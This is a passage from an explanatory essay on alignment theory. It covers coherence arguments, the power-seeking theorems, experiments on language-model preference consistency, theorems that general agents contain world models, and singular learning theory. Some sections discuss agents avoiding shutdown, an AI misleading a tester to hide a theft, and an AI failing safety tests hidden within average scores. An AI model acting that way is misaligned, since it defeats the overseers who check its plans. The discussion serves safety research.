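John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent would still have a reason to complete its preferences. The agent is like a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose one deal would give the first member 3 units of value and cost the second 1, and another deal would do the reverse. The committee vetoes both. If the members agreed in advance to accept both deals, each would gain 2, and the committee would be acting as if it maximised a single total. This works only if the agent foresees the deals and can bind itself to the agreement. There is thus a pressure towards complete preferences, but designers might be able to resist it. Thornley has since proposed using incomplete preferences for safety, by training AI to have no preference between shutting down sooner and later.

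### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah raised a more basic problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Even if every capable agent maximises expected utility, this may say nothing about what it does. Take any way of behaving, and define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the agent would take, and 0 otherwise

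Even a robot that twitches for ever perfectly maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, because the agent could rank the history that actually happened above all others.

Money pump arguments have the same problem. The trader who paid three cents to get back to A looks foolish only if all it cares about is what it holds at the end. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that a person who flies abroad and returns has also paid to end up where they started. Nobody thinks the airline has exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

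The argument has substantive content once we specify what the preferences are about. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a limited budget. The administrator could buy a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million, or dialysis machines that save three lives for $100,000 each. An administrator who bought the transplant and turned down a machine could save more lives by moving the money. Apart from complications with large, indivisible purchases, anyone who spends the budget well must act as if each life had a consistent price, even if they find the idea offensive.

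Katja Grace, who wrote the second AI Impacts essay, accepts Shah's logic but thinks coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. Real agents start with some preferences about the world, and removing conflicts among those preferences tends to make the agents pursue them more effectively. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

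One sensible way to define a goal-directed system is as one whose behaviour is largely explained by a short utility function. "Win at chess" is very short and predicts a great many moves, while a utility function that lists every twitch of a robot is as long as a description of the twitching, so it predicts nothing new. But people have to study a system to find out whether a short utility function explains its behaviour, so they can't assume in advance that one does for every capable agent.

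### Do most goals favour power?

The power-seeking theorems try to predict behaviour without knowing the goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents in a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward R(s) for being in each state s. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much future rewards count. If V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, then

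POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E averages over possible reward functions. A state has high POWER if an agent there could do well at many different goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between staying put and moving to one other place has a POWER of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

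The main theorem applies to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stay, and the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The agent goes to the state with the reward of 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six possible assignments, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If the room had 999 places to stay, the agent would avoid shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 assignments. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this: if one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, the first set is better than the second under most reward assignments. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

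The theorem holds for every distribution of rewards, including a single known reward function. But "most" refers to the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, all counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. Their proof covers only perfectly optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

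Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the theorem falls far short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements of its values would have made it do otherwise. The number of rearrangements matters only if training could easily have produced those other values, and the theorem does not address whether it could.

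Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how someone describes the environment. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either there is an easy way to make AI harmless, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

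Turner has become one of the theorem's critics. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned behaviour. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a trained system need not have reward as its goal. He has since warned that the original paper may mislead people into treating optimal policies as a guide to what reinforcement learning produces. The theorem is still useful as a warning about systems that come close to maximising a fixed reward over a long period.

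### How consistent are the preferences of language models?

Researchers can check whether today's models are becoming more consistent as they become more capable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, many times and in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each event x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

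P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. The better this fits a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

The fit improved with capability. Random answers about three events would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' answers did so less than 1 percent of the time. More capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its outcomes, as the expected-utility formula requires. When the team asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

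In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They turned 100 of the events into ladders of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version over an outside statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of the pairings of a ladder with an outside statement passed this test at every step. When the models compared two versions of an event directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so they had understood the ladders, but these choices conflicted with the ones they made against outside statements.

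The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure even if the curve rises overall, as most did. But the results do not support the claim that consistency grows with size. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3 percent of the time and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 percent. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped more than size did, raising the smallest one from 25.3 to 58.2 percent. Among models that reasoned, consistency also varied by subject, averaging 89 percent on questions about lives and species and 39 percent on personal freedom.

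Wording can matter even more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a group vote in which individual and collective interests conflict. The models chose one of the two options 4.3 percent of the time under the first description and 68.8 percent under the second. This is a serious inconsistency if the models' preferences are only about outcomes, but not necessarily if those preferences also depend on how the outcomes are described.

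### Do stated preferences motivate anything?

A model could answer questions consistently without pursuing what it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing what was at stake.

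The models' work for outcomes they ranked highly beat their work for outcomes they ranked low only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, so they had room to improve. They did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the stakes altogether, though they may not have believed in the sponsor. For the models tested, which did not include the most capable ones, a consistent ranking of outcomes was a poor predictor of how hard they worked.

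Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have similar preferences, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, some of the consistency they measured may come from learning human text rather than from a general pressure on capable agents. A system that learned without that text might be less consistent.

### Do errors become more consistent?

If capability made AI systems consistent, their mistakes should increasingly look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting errors into two parts:

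error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it variance. The team calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held when the team compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the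 second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the team trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger transformers made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, but their measurements support a weaker claim. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise while both shrink. Inconsistent answers are also compatible with a consistent goal. A chess player who always wants to win may blunder differently each game. The main tasks had clear right answers, whereas a misaligned goal would be most likely to appear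 where training had rewarded the wrong thing, and Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate in such cases. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, so systems that check their own work may become more consistent.

### What can be known in advance

The coherence arguments rule out almost no behaviour unless we know what an agent's preferences are about. Trading in circles, refusing to trade and twitching forever can each maximise some utility function over histories. The power-seeking theorems add a way of counting goals, but the count depends on how we divide the world into states, and it provides little evidence about which goals training produces.

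The arguments become informative once researchers know what the agent cares about. If a system competently pursues some result in the world, such as saving lives or making money, it should trade off its resources at roughly consistent rates. If the result lies far in the future and the system could not achieve it after shutdown, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, though something else it values may outweigh that reason. These predictions do not depend on the architecture, but researchers have to study a particular system's behaviour or internals to find out whether they apply.

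Competence also protects an agent only against the kinds of losses it has encountered. If training never includes a particular cycle of trades, it puts no pressure on the system to drop the preferences that make it vulnerable to that cycle. Selection theorems make this dependence explicit by starting from the tasks an agent must do well.

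## What must any capable agent have learned about its world?

A selection theorem describes the structure an agent must have if some process selected it for doing well in a class of environments. The process might be natural selection, neural network training or competition for profit. A researcher who scraps some agent designs and keeps others is also selecting, as *Understanding Selection Theorems* points out. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed a research programme to find more of these theorems.

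Wentworth came to the subject through bacteria. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but the models they write down are simple dynamical ones. In his research programme, he tries to work out when an agent really has a world model or a goal, what form each takes, and how they relate to the underlying physical system.

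Coherence theorems partly answer this question, but they assume that an agent interacts with the world only through predefined bets and has no internal state that affects its preferences. Humans and financial markets don't fit these assumptions, so Wentworth starts from what a selection process rewards.

A review posted under *Selection Theorems* argues that such results should hold for any architecture or training method, and compares them to a theorem about sorting. Any program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on. The review also argues that "agent" may be the wrong category, because a language model that has only learned to predict text is powerful but doesn't obviously pursue any goal.

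### The good regulator theorem

An early precursor to this work is about regulators, devices such as thermostats that keep some outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still dispute whether it proves the claim in its title, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

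Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) explains that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that the best regulator doesn't need randomness, so its action is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call any such function a model. A regulator that copies the state would therefore count as a model, and so would one that takes the same action in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly.

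In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first receives information X about the state S and stores a summary M, and only then learns which task it faces. If it must perform optimally and store as little as possible, and the variety of tasks it could face is rich enough, then M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each state given the information. The regulator is like a student who wants the shortest notes that will answer any possible exam question.

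Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, showed that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. This result is about how an observer can interpret the agent, so it doesn't establish what the agent has learned.

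### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that someone can check against the true environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. They define a learned world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

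The simplest goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals is a goal of depth n. A goal can also be a choice between alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

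The proof uses either-or goals, which let the agent choose between two options. Suppose a sticking door opens 30 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The tester has the robot push the door ten times and lets it choose whether it succeeds if the door opens at most r times or if the door opens more than r times. The two options require different first moves, so the tester can see which one the robot has chosen before the robot touches the door.

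| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | More than r |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than r |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than r |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most r |

A perfect robot changes its choice at r = 3. It would do so only if the door's true probability lay between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the tester knows the probability to within about 0.05. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose wrongly at r = 2 or r = 3, where the worse option is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one, but not at r = 1 or r = 4, so its choices still narrow down the probability. Repeating the test for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

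Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training. For a transition with P = 0.5, the bound gives:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
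| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that performs poorly must therefore have an accurate model if it maintains that performance on long enough goals. For example, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on goals with 10,001 steps.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times P. A perfect agent at that depth might not distinguish an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens.

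### Which agents meet the conditions?

The bottom row of the table describes an agent that would be hard to build, because small shortfalls compound. An agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of 100 stages succeeds about 37 percent as often as a perfect one. Over 1,000 stages, the figure is 0.004 percent. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version for agents that choose using only the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Nobody can therefore hold δ constant and increase n forever, though the original theorem still holds because it fixes n.

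At the other extreme, Richens and colleagues showed that even a perfect agent that optimizes only for the next step reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. A robot choosing the door most likely to open has to know which door that is, but not whether it opens 60 or 90 percent of the time. An agent needs a world model only when it has to combine several steps.

The team also tested agents that break the theorem's main assumption. They trained the agents on random walks of various lengths through a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle deeper goals. In this small environment, a low average failure rate was enough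 for the procedure to work.

### Average performance and random choices

Nayebi (2026) turns this observation into theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. He assumes only that the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable performance, is low on average over a set of tasks. He allows agents to choose actions at random, as many reinforcement-learning systems do.

His method reduces prediction to betting. Suppose an event has probability p, and the agent can bet for or against it. Let m be the distance between p and one half, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its regret is then

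δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the more likely of two outcomes has probability 0.8, an agent that always bets on the other one loses 75 percent of the achievable success. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 on such bets can therefore bet wrong at most 7 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets wrong loses only 4 percent, so low regret is almost no evidence that the agent knows which outcome is more likely.

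Applied to the door-pushing kind of goal, this again recovers the transition probabilities. However deep the goals are, though, Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, so depth no longer makes up for incompetence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to random choices but has a related limit, because its proof needs a failure rate below one half. An agent that chooses its first move by coin toss and then carries out the chosen option perfectly will do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but an observer can learn nothing from its choices.

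Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 sequences of successes and failures. He used goals that cover only two, such as one opening or a run of failures. If the door opens 30 percent of the time, an opening on the first push is less likely than three failures in a row (34 percent) but more likely than four (24 percent). A perfect agent therefore changes its choice when the run grows from three failures to four, and that point again reveals the probability.

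### When the agent sees only part of the world

Most real agents cannot see the full state of their environment, and Richens and colleagues left open what such agents must learn. Cifuentes proved that his result still holds for them, but he calls the conclusion counterintuitive. Even if every state looks identical, an optimal agent must in some sense know the underlying probabilities, because the goals refer to the hidden states and taking a long time carries no penalty. The agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, so only its first move requires knowledge, and it can even achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden world.

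Nayebi defines each test as a bet on whether a certain pattern of observations will follow a given series of actions. Even perfect answers don't reveal the probabilities, because an agent bets the same way on a 60 percent chance as on a 90 percent chance. To recover them, the tester has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning, and see where the agent switches. With K lotteries whose chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01 give a typical error of no more than 0.15.

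The same framework shows when an agent needs memory. For example, a robot might face two identical-looking corridors, one that probably leads to a charger and one that probably doesn't. It can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there. If its memory is the same in both, it must bet the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one. When the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, its average regret on these bets is at least 0.375, so an agent with lower regret must have remembered the difference. The theorem doesn't specify how it remembers. A transformer could look back at earlier tokens, while a recurrent network would have to carry the information in its state.

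### Modules and shared representations

Nayebi also shows that if the tasks fall into separate groups, an agent with very low regret must keep the distinctions that matter in each group. He calls this informational modularity, but it doesn't require separate modules, since one shared set of neurons could store all the distinctions. If the environment switches between hidden regimes that change the right bet, the agent must also keep track of the current regime. Nayebi compares the function of the variable that tracks the regime to that of an emotion, though he makes no claim about feelings.

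An agent can have low average regret without learning what a small group of tasks requires. If safety tests make up 1 percent of an evaluation, an agent could fail all of them and still have an average regret of only 0.01.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether capable agents come to represent the world alike. Another of his results gives conditions under which two agents' memories must be the same except for their labels, so that each can be translated into the other without loss. This holds if the agents' regret on the same tasks approaches zero, each remembers only the distinctions that affect a confident bet, and the tasks test all of these distinctions.

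The result depends heavily on the condition that agents remember nothing extra, which a large network trained on the internet is unlikely to meet. Even if two agents stored exactly the same information, the translation between them could be too complicated for a probe built for one to work on the other. The match also covers only histories that the evaluation includes. Nayebi summarizes this as "necessity is task-relative", meaning that a task family can only force an agent to make the distinctions that its tasks test.

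### What it means to contain a world model

All these theorems are about information that someone could recover from an agent's choices. They don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or that any part of it resembles one. An enormous table listing the right first move for every either-or goal would contain this information without simulating anything. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's activations must contain the information, since its choices depend on them. This gives interpretability researchers a reason to look for a world model in any sufficiently capable system, but no indication of where it is or what form it takes.

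Even when the recovered probabilities are exact, they don't always show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a light comes on. In one world, the light comes on after heads whatever the agent does. In another, pressing a button makes it come on after tails instead. In both worlds the light comes on half the time, with or without the button, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent doesn't press the button and the light comes on, pressing it would have made no difference in the first world and would have kept the light off in the second. Nayebi proves that the probabilities cannot settle such questions in general, so an investigator who wants to know whether a patient would have survived a different decision needs more than the extracted model.

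The assumption of a small, unchanging world is a practical limit as well as a mathematical one. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states. If an agent can take five actions in each state, there are more than five trillion possible transitions, each of which needs its own series of questions. Markets and societies also change in response to the agents in them, so their transition probabilities would not stay fixed.

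The theorems provide no information about what an agent wants. The agent in the theorems pursues whatever goal the tester gives it, whereas many worries about misalignment concern a system that pursues a different goal.

### Using the extracted model

Richens and colleagues see several uses for the theorem in safety. Some proposals for checking an AI's plans before it acts require an accurate model of the environment, but people may be unable to build one for a domain where the AI knows more than they do. The theorem suggests that the model could be extracted from the AI itself. The extraction procedure needs no access to parameters, and its accuracy improves as the agent becomes better at long tasks, which is when oversight matters most. However, a probe of the agent's internals might find knowledge that this procedure misses because the agent plans too poorly to use it.

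The procedure could also reveal mistaken beliefs. If an agent acts competently according to its own model of the world, even a false one, the same questions recover that model. An engineer could then look for places where it differs from reality. However, the engineer has to know whether the agent is competent in the real world or only according to its own model. Otherwise, the engineer could mistake a false belief for a fact about the environment.

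The procedure would run into the original difficulty of Eliciting Latent Knowledge if a tester used it on the guarded vault. A tester who asks the AI to choose between goals about what the camera will show learns only what the AI predicts about the camera. To learn about the diamond, the tester needs a goal that refers to the diamond itself, and needs the AI to interpret the goal that way. The theorem assumes that the tester and the AI already share a list of states. An AI trying to hide a theft could also choose its first moves to mislead the tester, since nothing forces it to sincerely pursue the tester's goals.

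Competence is also hard to verify, because the failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, δ is at most 0.4, since even the best agent cannot succeed more than 100 percent of the time. Calculating δ more precisely requires knowing the best achievable success rate, which depends on the probabilities the tester wanted to learn. Lu and colleagues prove that this problem cannot be solved by observing behaviour alone, because for an agent that does badly in the real environment, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

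They propose checking one transition at a time by asking the agent a series of either-or questions about it. They certify the transition if its true probability falls within the range that the agent's answers imply. For goals of depth 100, their bound limits the error on a certified transition to 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from the original theorem.

Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a 625-state maze, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent reached the key and door by nearly optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This agent planned with an explicit model, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a system whose knowledge is implicit. Lu and colleagues describe the method as a scoped audit for a trusted testbed. It requires the true probability of each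 transition, or a good estimate, so an auditor can use it to confirm that an agent understands something the auditor already knows, but not to learn anything new about the world.

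## Can a general theory of learning cover systems not yet built?

Selection theorems describe what information a capable agent must have, but systems that have the same information and do equally well in training can still behave differently later. In the guarded-vault problem, a truthful reporter and one that simulates a human observer both get every training example right. To predict which one a developer will get, researchers need a theory of how training arrives at one solution when several fit the data.

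Singular learning theory is a general theory of learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book. Its theorems apply to any model with adjustable parameters and a sufficiently smooth loss, including, in principle, designs not yet invented. Alignment researchers, many of them at the organisation Timaeus, use the theory to study how neural networks develop during training.

### Many settings, one function

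A tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes 6x when u = 2 and v = 3, and also when u = 1 and v = 6. All the pairs with uv = 6 lie on a curve, and moving along the curve doesn't change the network's behaviour. Large networks have much more freedom of this kind, because neurons can swap places and some parts may have no effect on the network's outputs on the training data. Classical statistics often assumes that each function has only one parameter setting. Models that break this assumption are called singular.

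The theory measures the freedom around a solution by volume. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly like

ε^λ

where the exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. If the loss is w² for a single parameter w, the settings within ε run from −√ε to √ε. Their length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is u² + v², they fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. A model with d parameters that the data pin down completely has λ = d/2.

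Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate the singular case with

K(u, v) = (u + v)²

Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged. The settings with a loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip's width and area are both proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2 even though the model has two parameters. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds 1/4 to λ, and a direction with no effect on the loss adds nothing.

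The coefficient λ can also be read as a number of bits. Halving ε cuts the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting whose loss is twice as close to the best achievable.

### Accuracy against simplicity

The theory treats learning as Bayesian. The learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting w. After n examples, it multiplies each probability by e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of a region then depends on its lowest loss and on how much of the region comes close to that loss.

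Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the region's best count for very little, because the exponential makes their probability tiny. The settings within about 1/n fill a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's share of the probability is therefore roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is now its lowest loss. The negative logarithm of this share is the region's *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

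The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose a crude solution has a loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but its λ is lower by 5. The crude solution pays 0.01n for its extra loss and saves 5 log n:

| Examples (n) | Cost of the extra loss | Saving from the lower λ | Favoured solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Crude |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
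| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | Accurate |

At 1,000 examples the odds favour the crude solution by tens of billions to one, and by 10,000 they are overwhelmingly against it. The formula omits smaller terms that could change the number of examples at which the odds reverse, but it suggests why a model might learn in stages, switching abruptly from one solution to a more complicated one.

If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the first term cancels and a Bayesian learner favors the one with the lower λ. If the truthful reporter and the human simulator were two such solutions, the learner would choose between them this way, but the theory doesn't specify which has the lower λ. Someone would have to measure both values, or design the training data to change them.

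### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling nearby parameters. They start at the trained setting w* and take many small steps of gradient descent with random noise added, plus a pull that keeps the parameters close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the samples stay close to w*. If it rises gently, they wander further. The two effects cancel, so each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 on average, however steep it is.

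The estimate works only if the samples stay near the solution. Ji and colleagues found that the usual settings moved each weight of Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the samples toward the solution strongly enough to prevent this made the estimate reflect only the pull. The researchers instead confined the samples to a region where the predictions stayed the same.

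Compression provides an independent check on the estimates. If a network's parameters can change in many directions with little effect on its performance, the network should tolerate having them stored less precisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in training. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing each parameter with fewer bits, the relationship was nearly linear for much of training. The estimator therefore seems to track something real in large models, although a correlation can't show that its values are correct.

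### What the theory assumes

The theorems don't refer to attention, recurrence or any other feature of a network's design, but they assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, that learning is Bayesian, and that data is plentiful. Ordinary networks already don't fully meet these assumptions. The ReLU function isn't smooth, because it has a kink at zero. Developers train networks by gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, say it is a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem, that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour.

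Some future systems would depart further from the theory's assumptions. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect what data it sees next, so the examples are not independent. If a system learned by updating a memory store while its parameters stayed fixed, researchers would have to treat the memories as parameters. If an AI wrote its successor's parameters directly, there might be no learning process to describe.

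The value of λ also depends on the architecture, even though its definition does not. A transformer and a recurrent network could compute the same function with different values of λ because they encode the function in different parameters. Researchers could apply the same formula to a new design, but they would need new measurements.

### Evidence from trained networks

Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes in the estimated coefficient marked stages of learning in small transformers. Wang and Murfet tried to control training, whereas those studies observed it as it happened.

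Their method uses *susceptibilities*, which measure how much some property of the learned solution would change if the training data shifted slightly. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how strongly a magnet responds to an outside field. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) simulated a magnet divided by a wall with one small gap. At moderate temperatures, a push on one atom could affect that atom's half of the magnet more than 25 times as strongly as the other half, so the responses revealed the wall without anyone having to look for it.

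For a network, researchers can estimate susceptibilities from the same kind of samples they use to estimate λ, without retraining. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data produces a change in the network's structure of

dμ = χ · dh

To get a particular change in structure, one solves this equation for dh. Wang and Murfet did so for a language model with 3 million parameters. They gave some tokens more weight in training and others less, which sped up or delayed the formation of the circuit that continues repeated patterns.

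Their second experiment is closer to the problem of the two reporters. Small transformers had to classify strings of brackets, and two algorithms fitted the training data perfectly. One checked that the brackets were properly nested, while the other only checked that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it would accept ")(". Wang and Murfet calculated how each training string affected the λ of each algorithm. The most influential strings were almost properly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adjusting the data accordingly and retraining changed the proportion of models that learned each algorithm. This was an easy case, because the researchers knew both algorithms in advance and could tell which one a model had learned. Nobody can yet describe a human simulator inside a large network with that precision.

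Ji and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the loss reveals which parts of a pretrained model do a particular job. They used interventions alone to identify a five-stage circuit in Pythia-1B that predicts the right closing bracket. They then measured how the loss curved around the parameters of each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

Their simplest measure, the Fisher trace, adds up the curvature in every direction. Changes in a component's Fisher trace between consecutive checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much removing that component affected the predictions. The result held on a fresh set of inputs. But most of the correlation came from a trend shared across the model. When the whole network was changing quickly, both numbers tended to change in most components. The correlation is therefore better evidence of when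 the model was learning than of which parts were learning to match brackets.

Two other measures were more specific to each component. One was based on how sharply predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down, and the other counted the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to λ. Even the count failed to follow the growth of a circuit component once it had formed. The Fisher trace is also an ordinary measure of curvature that researchers used long before applying singular learning theory to networks, so its success does little to show that the theory is needed. Although the theory is general, these tests used only transformers.

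### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

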